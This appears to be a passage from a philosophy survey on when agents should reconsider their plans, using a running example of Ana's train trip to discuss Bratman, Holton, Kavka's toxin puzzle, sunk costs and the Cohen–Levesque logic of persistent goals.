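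Livingston (1993), in *Le dilemme de Bratman*, retells Bratman's example of the deliberative form. During a televised debate, a politician sees his rival make a point unexpectedly well and wonders whether to go ahead with the attack he had prepared on that point. He realises he has no time to think it through and that improvising could go badly, so he keeps to the plan. He has deliberated about whether to reconsider the plan without actually reconsidering it. Livingston compares this to asking whether to reopen a file rather than studying it again, though he admits that asking can gradually become studying.

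The three forms call for different standards of judgement. We can assess the politician's decision not to reconsider like any other decision, by his reasons for it, and a policy by the reasons for adopting it. But Ana gave no thought to reconsidering when she thanked her friend, so there is no reasoning to assess. Bratman thinks that most cases are like hers, because people who regularly deliberated about whether to deliberate would get hopelessly stuck.

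### Judging a habit by its results

For nonreflective cases, Bratman therefore judges a person's habits of reconsideration by their expected long-term effect on how well she satisfies her rational desires, and he judges each case by the habit behind it. If the habit is good enough, it was reasonable of her not to reconsider. If it was also reasonable of her to form the intention, it is reasonable for her to still have it and to act on it.

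A good habit of reconsidering plans will sometimes go wrong. Suppose that in a year Ana hears a hundred pieces of news that might bear on her plans. Reconsidering always takes 3 minutes, and it would save her 20 minutes in each of five cases and nothing in the rest. If she reconsiders every time, she spends 300 minutes to save 100. If she never does, she neither spends nor saves any time, which leaves her 200 minutes better off. Now suppose she has a feel for what matters, and reconsiders in four of the five cases that deserve it and in ten that do not. She spends 42 minutes and saves 80, a net gain of 38. She still misses one case in which she should have reconsidered, but on Bratman's account it was not unreasonable of her to miss it.

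Bratman asks only that the effect of a habit exceed some appropriate threshold, not that it be the best possible. He also considers effects other than lost time. In his 1987 book, he describes someone constantly on the alert for dangers who reconsiders a walk to the library when she hears of a smog alert. Her vigilance may sometimes protect her, but it may also make her so fearful that she is worse off in the long run.

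According to Livingston, Bratman suggests that reasonable habits of reconsideration normally respond to problems *for* a plan rather than problems *posed by* a plan. If someone intends to give a lecture, a sore throat and a fever give her reason to reconsider it, but having to choose whether to sit or stand does not. Bratman also thinks that a reasonable person will tend to reconsider when much is at stake and she has a good opportunity. Livingston offers falling asleep as a counterexample. Most people care a great deal about sleeping well and have hours each night in which to review how they go about it, but anyone who lies awake reviewing it is already having trouble sleeping.

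Livingston's main objection is to the second tier of Bratman's theory. Suppose someone irrationally and wrongly concludes that her project has hit an insurmountable obstacle, and starts to reconsider the whole thing. Bratman excuses this episode if her habits are good on the whole. Livingston would judge it directly, by asking whether her reasons supported reconsidering at least as well as not reconsidering. One complaint is that we seldom know enough about unconscious reasoning to do this. He replies that we seldom know the long-term effects of a person's habits either.

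He seems right about the faulty inference, since good habits elsewhere do not make it less faulty. It is also unclear which habit to judge. When Ana ignores a forecast, she may be showing a habit of ignoring forecasts, of ignoring news when she is tired, or of trusting trains, and these habits may have very different results. But direct judgement helps less when she fails to notice something. If she didn't notice a poster about Friday's engineering works, she made no inference that we could criticise. We can only ask whether she pays enough attention to posters in general, which is a question about her habits.

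### Rule-worship

Suppose Ana's habits would lead her to turn down the lift, but her friend adds that he will pass her door and arrive an hour before the train. She sees at once that she would be better off going with him, even counting the phone calls. She values her habits only because they serve her well, so it is hard to see why she should follow them now.

This objection is Smart's charge of rule-worship, applied to habits. A rule consequentialist faces the same charge if he keeps a promise made to a dying person on a desert island when breaking it would do more good. Bratman notes that the charge applies only to "reflective agents", who ask for a justification of both the rules they accept and their particular actions. His theory is meant for such people, so he has to answer the charge.

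He could say that any good habit makes an exception for obvious cases, and in 1987 he assumed something close to that. By 1992 he no longer thought he could rely on it, because if habits are judged by their results, a habit with no such exception might sometimes be the better one. So he restricted the theory. Ana must reconsider when it is obvious to her that she would do better to think again and she has no special reason to distrust her judgement, just as she must if she learns that the train is cancelled. The two-tier account applies only to the remaining cases, in which her habits settle whether she reconsiders.

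The restricted account claims less than the original. Bratman can excuse Ana for failing to notice that the lift is better, but he never asks her to ignore something she has noticed. This answers the charge, but it may give up some benefits of coordination that go only to people who stick to their arrangements even after noticing something better.

Edward McClennen, whose 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* defends "resolute choice", thinks a rational agent can gain those benefits. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, the example that McClennen and Bratman argue over, the agent profits from intending to do something that she will later have no ordinary reason to do. Bratman took McClennen to be defending the two-tier theory without restriction. Laura DeHelian and McClennen rejected this reading in a 1993 comment. They argued that McClennen's view, like Bratman's restriction, reduces the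 problem of rule-worship, and that Bratman could adopt this view without giving up anything central to his theory of plans.

McClennen's resolute agent sticks to a useful policy only when both his earlier self and his later self can reasonably expect to benefit from it. Suppose Ana's sister swapped her shift only because Ana is known for turning up. On Friday morning Ana would rather stay in bed, even allowing for her sister's annoyance. But the Friday Ana has benefited from the policy too, because the visit would not have been arranged without it. A resolute Ana therefore gets up, and she can say that she is keeping the policy because it benefits her rather than out of rule worship.

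Smart could reply that by Friday Ana's sister has already swapped the shift, whatever Ana does next. Bratman would agree that if Ana has made no promise and deliberates afresh, she should consider only what will happen from then on. McClennen would have her compare whole courses of action, including the one in which people do not make arrangements with her. Counting benefits alone cannot settle the argument, because the two sides disagree about which benefits are still relevant on Friday.

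Bratman conjectured that the unrestricted theory might suit the design of artificial planners. A designer can build in whichever strategies of reconsideration work best in the long run, without having to justify each act to herself. DeHelian and McClennen saw no need for separate standards for human and artificial intelligence. Bratman's own reasoning also implies that the relevant difference is whether an agent reflects, rather than whether it is human. A program that assessed both its strategies and its particular acts by their results would face Smart's problem as much as Ana does.

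### Can a bad decision support itself?

Suppose Ana decides on a whim to take the 5:00 coach, which is slower, more expensive and colder than the train. If her decision gave her a reason to take the coach, she could make any foolish option more reasonable just by choosing it. Bratman calls this bootstrapping, and it is why he doubts that intentions are inherently things one ought to keep.

The debating politician raises a subtler version. Suppose his plan of attack was bad from the start. He is still rational not to reopen it in front of the cameras, but if that were enough to make his intention rational, lack of time would turn a bad plan into a good one. Livingston explains that Bratman avoids this by looking at the intention's history. An agent is rational in still having an intention only if it was rational to form it and has been rational not to reconsider it since. The politician meets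 the second condition but fails the first. We can therefore advise him to carry on with his plan, since he has nothing better, and still criticise him for adopting it.

That answer concerns when an intention is rational, but some philosophers go further and deny that intentions provide reasons for action at all. Broome holds that a decision only rules out the combination of deciding to do something, not repudiating the decision, and not doing it. Ana can comply by taking the coach or by repudiating her decision to take it, so the decision alone never supports taking the coach. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) asks why she should have to repudiate the decision at all if she can do so at any time without being irrational. Broome's answer is partly causal: people usually retain their intentions until they carry them out, and they could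 not finish anything that takes time if they didn't. Ferrero thinks this makes a decision too much like a lit fuse, because it would explain how Ana ends up on the coach but not how she is governing herself when she boards.

Bratman later proposed a similar rule with an extra condition. Under it, Ana is irrational if she decided to take the train, has confidently thought ever since that her grounds support that decision, and then does not take it. This rule does not bootstrap either, because she can always reassess her grounds.

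Other philosophers accept that decisions give people reasons and try to identify those reasons. Velleman argues that decisions must give reasons, because otherwise people could control their future conduct only by treating their later selves as passive instruments. Sarah Paul offers an indirect reason for Ana to keep her decisions. Each time Ana breaks one, she gives herself evidence that her decisions do not settle what she does, and this weakens an ability she will want on other occasions. Paul's reason at least limits bootstrapping, since a small loss of confidence could hardly justify a much worse journey.

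Nefsky and Tenenbaum, in *Extended Agency and the Problem of Diachronic Autonomy*, object that such reasons are the wrong ones. If you decide at breakfast to have a burrito for lunch because it will be delicious, then on Paul's view you eat it at noon partly to protect your capacity to make decisions. They also argue that putting rational pressure on someone, whether through a reason or a requirement, can be a way of coercing her. In one of their examples, a person who wants his laundry done scatters it over the floor of a neighbour who is planning to clean her house. If an earlier self controlled a later one by similar means, the fact that the later self was responding rationally would not remove the problem.

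### Trusting an earlier decision

Ferrero thinks that a decision can provide a reason without bootstrapping or manipulation, if the reason comes from a division of deliberative labour between earlier and later selves. On Monday, Ana chose the 9:00 with a clear head and the timetable in front of her. At six on Friday morning, she is half asleep and remembers only that she chose it. She can treat that memory as a substitute for the decision she would make now if she could think properly.

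The idea comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of "protected" reasons, which combine an ordinary reason to do something with a second-order reason to disregard some of the considerations that would otherwise bear on the choice. Ferrero thinks that once Ana has made a decision, she can normally disregard all of them, but only under four conditions. Her earlier self must not have been irrational or otherwise unfit to decide. Her circumstances for deliberating must not have improved since. Her earlier self must have decided from her present standpoint, with the same cares and values. And she must reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion if she deliberated under conditions as good as Monday's.

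If Ana chose the coach irrationally, her decision fails the first condition, so a foolish decision does not support itself. Monday's decision also does not bind her if by Friday she has learned something that changes the case for the coach, or no longer wants to see her sister. Ferrero can also explain why it makes sense to rely most on an old decision when one is least able to make a new one. Ana might well decide differently at six in the morning, but that would be because she was tired.

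Ferrero's condition that she would decide the same way again is close to requiring that *p* be small in the inequality. But when *p* is large and *g* is tiny, the condition can fail even though the question should stay closed. Suppose Ana is almost sure that an hour with the timetable would turn up a connection two minutes faster. Saving two minutes is plainly not worth an hour's search, so she should leave the matter closed. She can't justify this by saying that she would decide the same way again, because she expects that she wouldn't. Her reason to stay with the 9:00 is the time the search would take, not trust in her earlier judgement.

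### Doubts about a separate norm

Each of these explanations assumes that there is something special to explain. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, cites Raz, Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum as suggesting that no norms apply to intentions as such. He goes further, arguing that we can understand how people coordinate their own conduct without positing a mental state of intending. Tenenbaum, in *Minimalism about Intention*, holds that intentions should have a far more modest place in the theory of practical rationality, and that the main role belongs to actions. Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue more narrowly that we can explain how someone follows an earlier decision and still acts autonomously without supposing that past decisions create reasons or requirements. When Ana boards the train on Friday, she is acting on an intention she freely formed on Monday. She is the same agent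 on both days, so nobody is being manipulated and there is no problem to solve.

A sceptic can also explain what is wrong with endless reconsideration without adding a rule against reopening settled questions. Thinking about trains is itself an action, and Ana can do it at the wrong time. If she spends Wednesday evening comparing connections until the shops close, she can't buy the present she wanted to give her sister. If she is still wondering on Friday at nine, she misses the train. In both cases she fails to take the means to something she wanted to do, which is a failure of ordinary means-end reasoning.

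The point is harder to resist when reconsidering does no harm. Suppose Ana is lying in the bath with nothing else to do. For the tenth time she goes over whether to take the train, quite enjoys it, and concludes that she will. It is hard to fault her. Bratman can reply that someone who could never leave a question closed would be a poor planner, even if she did no harm tonight. But a sceptic can accept this, because it is a claim about which habits are useful. Bratman's two-tier account also rests on usefulness, so the two sides are closer than they seem. They still disagree about whether Ana is open to criticism for breaking a useful habit when doing so does her no harm.

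Intentions might be stable even without a separate habit of not reconsidering them. *Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a comment published alongside Bratman's essay, treats their resistance to reconsideration as a by-product of how an agent schedules its thinking. Any agent whose reasoning takes time has to consider some questions before others. On Wednesday Ana still has to choose a present, find her suitcase and answer her sister's message. She has already chosen a train, so she turns to the other tasks and never gets round to reconsidering it, which looks like resolve from the outside. The comment concludes that this effect arises in every system whose reasoning takes time or other resources, so it gives no grounds for distinguishing human from artificial reasoners.

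The bath example helps distinguish this explanation from Bratman's. If Ana's intention is stable only because other problems come first, she should start thinking about the train again as soon as she has nothing more pressing to think about. If she is disposed to treat the question as settled, she should tend to leave it alone even then, unless she gets a reason to reopen it. On busy days, she would behave the same way under either explanation.

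### Plans dropped without a second thought

Bratman's account of stability also rests on the simplifying assumption that people abandon an intention only after some form of reconsideration. He admits in a note that this is not always true. In an earthquake, he might drop his plan to play bridge that evening without reconsidering anything. Makowski thinks such cases are too common to set aside, especially in travel, business and politics, where circumstances change quickly.

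Makowski first separates stability from inertia, which Bratman treated as the same thing in his early work. Inertia is an intention's passive tendency to last until the time for action. A stable planner also has to respond to what happens around her, and sometimes she can keep a larger project going only by dropping part of it. Makowski therefore adds a norm of plasticity, which requires an agent to be ready to modify a plan in light of new information about its environment. This involves deliberately leaving some of the means open and having substitutes in mind.

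In one of his examples, a man who has long wanted to see Asia plans a holiday in Japan. When a tsunami floods the area, he starts to plan a visit to Singapore instead. In another, a businessman called Mark prepares for a merger and considers no alternative. He reorganises his company and pays for advertising, but the other firm withdraws for a better offer, leaving him with heavy losses. Mark had plenty of stability in the sense of inertia, and the snowball effect made his position worse because each step towards the merger added to what he stood to lose.

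The examples are better evidence for the advice to keep alternatives ready than for the claim that people revise plans without reconsidering them. The traveller who switches from Japan to Singapore has surely reconsidered where to go, even if he never questioned going to Asia. Bratman already requires people to reconsider plans they have come to believe are impossible, so he would not defend Mark for sticking with the merger once the other firm had left. Makowski's more distinctive point is that how firmly someone should hold a plan depends on how quickly her surroundings change, as well as on her habits.

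Giving up a plan doesn't prove that a person reconsidered it. If the station catches fire on Friday and Ana runs, she gives up her plan to take the 9:00 train without reopening the question of whether to take it.

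## Hard cases: temptation, the toxin puzzle, ties and sunk costs

A fire gives Ana a reason she did not have when she made her plan. It is harder to say what she should do when everything happens as she expected, but she would no longer choose what she planned when the time comes.

### Resolutions and temptation

Ana has to get up at six on Friday, so on Thursday afternoon she decides to be in bed by eleven. At eleven, as she expected, she wants to watch one more episode of a series. She also now thinks staying up is better, because she could sleep on the train and her sister won't mind if she is a little dull at lunch. According to Liberman, in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Holton holds that temptation normally shifts a person's judgement of what is best as well as her desires.

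Philosophers traditionally identify weakness of will with akrasia, acting against one's own judgement of what is best. That doesn't describe Ana if she stays up, because at eleven she judges that staying up is best. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, proposes instead that weak-willed people give up their resolutions too readily. He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to defeat contrary inclinations she fears she will have. Someone who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to is akratic without being weak-willed. He would be weak-willed if he had vowed many times to give it up and gave in to every rare steak. If Ana switches restaurants because she suddenly fancies noodles, she is fickle rather than weak-willed, since she never meant her plan to withstand such a craving.

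Holton does not think people should keep every resolution. He imagines resolving to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. If the thirst after a day is far worse than he expected, he would be stubborn to carry on. He also does not call it weakness when someone gives up a resolution because she now thinks it rested on a false premise, even if she is wrong, unless the temptation itself produced the thought. Ana's idea about sleeping on the train could be of either kind. If she has just learned that the seats recline, she has new information. If the idea came to her only as the credits rolled, she should be suspicious of it.

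Holton uses the case of a smoker to test whether sticking to a resolution takes anything more than desires. The smoker would rather give up soon than not, but whenever someone offers him a cigarette, he would rather smoke that one. He can satisfy both preferences by smoking this one and giving up later, so if he always acts on his strongest desire, he never gives up. He could avoid this if he believed that refusing this cigarette would make him give up for good and that smoking it would mean he never did. But a well-informed smoker will find both hard to believe, because later refusals are harder than the first and many people succeed only after several attempts. A strong enough desire to be resolute would also let him give up, but Holton thinks it would have to be close to a fetish.

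He mainly objects that these explanations treat self-control as the stronger desire winning, whereas exercising self-control feels like effort. He cites evidence that people who hold back their emotions or thoughts show raised blood pressure and pulse. This supports the claim that self-control takes effort, but it is weaker evidence for a separate faculty of will-power, since a conflict between two strong desires might be tiring too.

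Even if Ana has the will-power to switch off the television, using it may not be rational, because she would apparently be acting against her own judgement. In *Rational Resolve* (2004), Holton answers by extending the two-tier theory from what Ana should do to what she should believe. She can rationally leave closed both the question of when to go to bed and the question of when it would be best to go. If she does, she never judges that she should stay up. She would have judged so if she had thought about it, but she is entitled not to think about it.

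That helps only if the question stays closed. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) considers someone who has already concluded that he should smoke one last time, and suggests that he consider that he is disagreeing with his own past judgement. Ana could do the same at eleven. On Thursday afternoon she knew about the train and her sister's good nature, and she still chose an early night. She has learned nothing since and is now sitting in front of the screen, so she has some reason to trust what she decided that afternoon over what she thinks now.

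Liberman doubts that a resolution can prevent reconsideration. Holton analyses a resolution as an intention to do something and a second-order intention to keep the first. Liberman objects that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. If Ana can persuade herself that she will sleep on the train, she can also persuade herself that it is childish to be rigid about bedtimes. Holton's best reply is probably to rely less on the second intention and more on the effort of not thinking about the matter, but then Ana's resolution is only as stable as her will-power.

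### The no-regret condition

Bratman's account of temptation applies even if the agent reconsiders her intention. His example in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) is a woman who likes to read after dinner and also loves good beer. Before dinner she prefers one beer and a book to several beers and no book, because she cannot concentrate after a second beer. Once she has drunk the first, she prefers a second to the book. After dinner she returns to her original preference, as she knew all along she would.

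Alberts's *Bratman on Intending* sets out the two theories that Bratman wants to improve on. A "sophisticated" planner adopts only plans that she will still prefer when the time comes to act, so the woman could never settle on one beer. A "resolute" planner carries out any plan that was best when she made it, unless she gets unexpected information or her basic values change. Bratman thinks the first theory allows too little stability and the second too much. He adds the condition that, other things being equal, an agent should keep to a plan she now prefers to abandon if she will later be glad she kept to it and would later regret abandoning it.

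The woman should therefore stop at one beer, and Ana should go to bed. Ana can reach this conclusion at eleven o'clock, even while reconsidering whether to go to bed, by thinking about how she will feel at lunch on Friday. This is an advantage over Holton's account, but she must predict her feelings accurately while temptation is distorting her judgement. If she has convinced herself that she will sleep on the train, she will also expect no regrets.

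Hinchman, in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, finds two faults in the condition. First, any action can turn out badly, so nobody can require an agent to expect no regret about the results. If Ana goes to bed at eleven and lies awake until three, she will be disappointed, but she need not regret having trusted her decision. Hinchman thinks only regret about trusting the decision matters.

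Hinchman's other objection concerns when the agent looks back. Bratman has her do so from "plan's end", after which her attitude to the action will no longer change. Hinchman imagines someone who is about to join a cult that will teach him to hate his parents for the rest of his life. He still loves them, so he decides to spend a last affectionate week with them, though he expects to regret it permanently. This doesn't make his intention unstable or foolish, because he doesn't think the regret will be fair. The example is far-fetched, but it seems right that a corrupted later judgement should have no more authority than a corrupted present one. However, if Bratman's condition counts only fair regret, it needs an independent account of which regrets are fair.

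### The toxin puzzle

The condition also has to handle a case that looks like the opposite of temptation. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes an eccentric billionaire who offers you a vial of toxin. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and you are free to change your mind once you have the money. Suppose he makes Ana the offer. There are four possible outcomes:

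| | Ana drinks | Ana doesn't drink |
|---|---|---|
| **She intends to at midnight** | A million dollars and a day's illness | A million dollars |
| **She doesn't intend to at midnight** | A day's illness | Nothing gained or lost |

She would happily be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, and she only has to form an intention of the kind people form many times a day. But the money will or won't be in her account by ten in the morning, and nothing she does in the afternoon can change that. In either row of the table, she is better off not drinking, so in the afternoon she will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She can work this out tonight and expects no news that would change it, so she expects not to drink. She might try to intend to drink now and change her mind in the morning, but if that is her plan, she does not intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, she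 intends to intend to. At midnight, the scanner therefore detects no intention to drink.

Kavka rules out the obvious workarounds, so Ana may not promise someone else that she will drink, hire someone to kill her if she doesn't, have a hypnotist implant the intention, or arrange to forget the relevant facts. He concludes that intentions are only partly voluntary, because reasons for action constrain what we can intend, much as evidence constrains what we can believe.

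Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, compares several explanations of what goes wrong. One is that only reasons for doing something can be reasons for intending to do it. But people sometimes decide for the sake of having decided. Ana might choose between two restaurants now so that she can stop thinking about dinner and get on with her work. Kavka's own explanation is that people cannot intend to do what they believe they will have no good reason to do. Alfred Mele offers a counterexample in Ted, who suffers from a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across. Ted cannot avoid drinking it, but he can influence whether he does so intentionally. His intentions also persist unless he finds sufficient reason to revoke them. He has no good reason to drink, but since he is going to be ill anyway, he has no reason to revoke an intention to drink either.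 He can therefore form one and collect the million.

Mele concludes that the rest of us can't intend to drink the toxin because we believe that we won't even try to drink it. Rudy-Hiller thinks that we believe this because we expect to have no motive that could explain our drinking it intentionally, even one that wouldn't justify drinking it. Both proposals allow that Bratman's cyclist intends to stop at the bookstore, since he has a motive for stopping and doesn't believe that he won't try.

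### Would a resolute agent drink?

David Gauthier and McClennen are the best-known dissenters. Rudy-Hiller reports that, on Gauthier's view, Ana has a reason to drink once she has formed the intention, because drinking is part of the best course of action open to her. Gauthier assumes that she cannot choose a course of intending to drink and then not drinking. Her options are then a million dollars with a day's illness, or nothing, and the first is plainly better. If Ana is resolute in McClennen's sense, she can reason in the afternoon as she would about getting up on Friday, telling herself that she is rich only because she is someone who goes through with such plans.

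Bratman replies that this ignores when Ana is deciding, since by the afternoon she controls only whether she becomes ill. His no-regret condition gives the same answer. The woman with the beer will be glad she kept to her plan, whereas Ana would regret drinking the toxin and would not regret refusing it. Bratman also accepts a "linking principle", which says that a planner may form an intention for the benefits of having it only if she expects that it will be rational to carry it out. Ana cannot expect this, so she cannot rationally form the intention, and she does not get the million.

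If being rational in Bratman's sense costs people a million dollars, they might ask whether they should want to be. Suppose the billionaire came every week. In a year, a resolute Ana would collect 52 million dollars and be ill for 52 days, while Bratman's Ana would collect nothing. Holton agrees with Bratman about a single offer, but not about a world where such offers are common. He imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life only to people who intend to endure pointless suffering later. In that world, it would be rational for people to train themselves and their children not to reconsider such intentions. People with that training could expect to drink the toxin, so they could intend to drink it.

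Hinchman objects that even if such offers were common, Ana's situation on any particular afternoon would be the same. She would still have the money, see that drinking would gain her nothing, and "feel like an idiot" afterwards. This shows that an agent who thinks about the vial should not drink from it. Holton can accept that, because he claims only that she may have trained herself not to think again, whereas Gauthier claims that she should reaffirm the plan after thinking again. But she can notice without effort that the money has arrived, and Bratman's restricted theory requires her to reconsider in such obvious cases. Her training would have to be strong enough to stop her from acting on something she can plainly see.

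### Hinchman's account of stability through narrative

Hinchman wants to explain why Ana's feelings the day after tomorrow should matter tonight. He compares forming an intention to telling a story, in which the Ana who decides is the narrator, the Ana who acts is a character, and a still later Ana is the audience. When she decides to go to bed at eleven, she expects the later Ana to find the story believable, as something that she would do and that made sense, though she does not expect the Ana on the sofa to enjoy it. On the sofa she can be "swept along" by looking ahead to that audience, without deliberating again.

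He borrows an example from Velleman. One way to start giving up smoking is to go to a party imagining that you are a non-smoker. You know this is false, but you get caught up in the part, and lighting a cigarette would no longer make sense. Ana cannot do the same with the toxin, because she already knows that she would look back and wonder how she could have trusted such an intention. Hinchman calls this reaction "trust-regret" in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?* (2017).

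People do not usually notice themselves telling such stories. Hinchman explains this with an observation by the psychologist Daniel Stern. A nine-month-old baby carried on playing as if nothing had happened when his mother jiggled him in time with his excitement, but he stopped and looked round when she deliberately jiggled him too slowly or too vigorously. An influence can therefore go unnoticed as long as it fits what the person is doing. Hinchman thinks that a growing child learns to provide this kind of response for herself, and that a decision normally guides her later conduct just as smoothly.

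Stern's observation concerns how a mother can affect a baby, so it gives only limited support to a claim about adults' plans. Hinchman offers the link as a hypothesis, and allows that beings less invested in stories might keep their intentions stable in some other way. The account is most convincing for projects with some drama in them, such as giving up smoking, and less so for Ana's intention to buy a ticket on Wednesday. It also allows an intention to be stable without being sensible. A gambler may find the story of his last great bet entirely believable, and on Hinchman's view even an addict deceiving himself can have stable intentions. Hinchman regards this as an advantage over Bratman's later view, which requires a more coherent agent. But it makes his account more useful for explaining how people keep to their plans than for judging which plans they should keep.

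### Ties and incomparable options

In the temptation and toxin cases, Ana knows which option she prefers at each moment, but in a tie she has no preference. If the 9:00 and 9:30 trains suit her equally well and she has booked the 9:00, a change fee of even one euro gives her an ordinary reason to stay with it. If changing is free, she can switch as often as she likes at no loss, unless she keeps switching until she has missed both trains. She is then in the position of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. Psychologists have based navigation experiments on this problem.

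Options that are incomparable, rather than equally good, are more troublesome. Suppose Ana wants to take an evening course and cannot rank carpentry against sign language. If they were exactly tied, a small discount on one would decide the matter, but she finds that only a difference of more than 1,000 euros would. She enrols in carpentry. Before term starts she feels drawn to sign language, and changing would cost her a deposit of 400 euros. That is not enough to make carpentry the better choice, so she changes. She then changes back, and later changes again, losing another 400 euros each time. At each change she compares the two courses correctly, counting only the 400 euros still at stake. She ends up learning sign language and has lost 1,200 euros, so she would have been better off choosing either course at the start and keeping it.

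If her first decision gave her a reason to stay, that reason would have to be worth more than 600 euros to keep her from switching, since it and the 400-euro deposit must together exceed 1,000. But then Ana could make either course over 600 euros more attractive just by enrolling in it, which is bootstrapping. Broome's rule avoids bootstrapping but doesn't stop her from switching, because she repudiates her earlier decision each time. The no-regret condition doesn't clearly forbid the first switch either, because sign language at an extra 400 euros is still no worse in her eyes than carpentry, so she need not wish that she had stayed.

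In *The Act of Choice* (2006), Holton suggests another source of stability. He argues that people need to choose because they often cannot judge which option is best, and that these judgements often come after the choice. After a week of looking at chisels, Ana may come to think carpentry is better. She would then stick with it because of her new judgement, and her past choice would matter only because it caused that judgement.

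If her judgement never settles, she still has a good reason to stop reopening the question. No single switch is a mistake, but she can foresee that switching freely will cost her money and bring her nothing she prefers. She loses very little by leaving the question closed, since neither course is better. The policy can therefore be sensible even if her past decision adds nothing to the merits of carpentry. She should reconsider if she learns something that makes sign language clearly better.

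### Sunk costs and plans that still matter

If Ana refuses to change courses because she has already paid for carpentry, she may be making a different mistake. A sunk cost is one she cannot recover whatever she does next, and most economists think it should not affect her choice. Holton points out that sunk costs do affect people. The more a smoker has suffered in refusing cigarettes, the more he may want to go on refusing, so as not to waste the effort. This can help him, because if he knows he thinks this way, he has some reason to believe that refusing one cigarette now will make it easier to refuse the next.

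Sunk costs are easy to confuse with stability because people tend to spend money on a plan while building other plans around it. By Wednesday, Ana has paid 40 euros for a train ticket that she cannot return or resell, and her sister has arranged to meet the 9:00. If Ana turns down a more comfortable lift, she may want to avoid wasting the 40 euros or to protect the arrangement with her sister. The money is gone either way, but taking the lift would force her sister to rearrange her morning.

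To tell these explanations apart, an observer would have to vary the money and the arrangement separately. The observer would randomly assign people in Ana's position to pay for the ticket or get it free, because those who choose to pay may care more about the trip. Within each group, half would have a sister waiting at the station and half would not. Everyone would get the same offer of a lift. If those who paid kept to the train more often than those who didn't, with the same arrangements in place, that would be evidence of a sunk-cost effect, provided that they were not just afraid of looking wasteful. If those with a sister waiting kept to it more often, whether or not they had paid, their other plans would be part of the explanation.

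The observer could also remove the arrangement later. If Ana hears on Thursday that her sister can't come to the station after all, nobody else's plans depend on the train any more, but she still can't get the 40 euros back. Someone protecting the arrangement should now be readier to accept the lift, while someone trying to get her money's worth should be as reluctant as before. Some people might keep to the train even with a free ticket and nobody waiting. They may be treating the question as settled, or they may not have thought about the lift yet. Asking them to compare the two journeys would not show which, because it would reopen the question in both cases. It would help identify people who care about the 40 euros, since they would still have that reason to take the train after comparing.

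## Logics of persistent goals and intention revision

A philosopher can say that Ana should keep her plan unless she has good reason to drop it, and leave readers to judge which reasons are good, but anyone who wants to build a planning machine has to specify those reasons. The best-known attempt to do so is a logic that the computer scientists Cohen and Levesque published in 1990 in *Intention is choice with commitment*. It sets out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They offered their principles both as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action.

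### Goals as chosen futures

In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel (2005) restates this logic before trying to repair it. A possible world is a complete course of events, past and future. On Monday evening, some of these worlds fit everything Ana believes. She believes a statement *p*, written BEL(*p*), if *p* is true in all of them. She has also chosen a set of worlds, and *p* is one of her goals, written GOAL(*p*), if it is true in all of those. She stays at home on Friday in some of her belief worlds, but she takes the 9:00 train in all her goal worlds.

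Cohen and Levesque make goals consistent by requiring that there be at least one goal world and that every goal world also be a belief world. Ana believes that she can't both take the 9:00 and see the dentist at 10:00, so she does both in none of her belief worlds, and therefore in none of her goal worlds. This turns Bratman's requirement of strong consistency into a relation between two sets of worlds, which no agent in the logic can violate. If Ana accepted both appointments and had both as goals anyway, she could not be represented in the logic, let alone classified as irrational. The logic therefore builds in the strict form of the constitutive claim.

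"Goal" is also much broader here than in ordinary speech. The sun rises on Friday in every world that Ana thinks possible, so it rises in all her goal worlds, which makes Friday's sunrise one of her goals.

### The persistent goal

Let *p* be the statement that Ana has travelled on Friday's 9:00 train. The logic writes ◇*p* for "*p* is true now or at some later time" and □*p* for "*p* is true from now on". LATER(*p*) means that *p* is false now but will come true, or ¬*p* ∧ ◇*p*. Ana has a persistent goal that *p* if she meets three conditions:

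1. BEL(¬*p*): she believes that she has not yet made the journey.
2. GOAL(LATER(*p*)): she makes it later in every future she has chosen.
3. She does not stop having that goal until BEL(*p*) or BEL(□¬*p*): she believes either that she has made the journey or that she never will.

On Monday Ana knows that she has not travelled yet, and she has settled on travelling, so she meets the first two conditions. The third concerns the rest of the week. If she takes the train, she believes *p* and the goal ends. If the railway cancels the 9:00, she believes that *p* will never be true, and she must drop the goal because none of her belief worlds now contains the journey. Neither a forecast of drizzle nor her friend's lift gives her either belief, so she must keep the goal, even if her friend would pass her door and get her there an hour before the train. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting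 Together*, therefore call such an agent "fanatically" committed.

Bratman would disapprove of this Ana, since he thinks she must reconsider when she can plainly see that it would be better to. In another way, the definition is less demanding than his view, because it restricts when she drops the goal but not when she thinks about it. She could reopen the question every hour until Friday and still have a persistent goal, as long as she always decided on the train again.

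Persistent goals do not agglomerate, as Creel's list of the logic's properties shows. Suppose Ana is at work and has one persistent goal to be at her sister's and another to be at home. She can achieve both, but not at the same moment, so she has no persistent goal of being in both places at once. Her chosen futures must still contain both, one after the other. This failure of agglomeration is harmless because it concerns timing, unlike the failures that worried Bratman.

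### Keeping a goal for a reason

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes use a definition that differs slightly from the one in the 1990 article because it includes the agent's reason, *q*. Its third condition lets Ana stop having the goal once she believes *p*, believes □¬*p*, or believes ¬*q*. Let *q* be the statement that she has the goal of visiting her sister on Friday. If her sister calls off the visit on Thursday, Ana gives up that goal, knows that she has given it up, and may also drop the goal of taking the train, although the train is still running. The definition doesn't require her to drop it, so she could decide to travel anyway because she likes trains.

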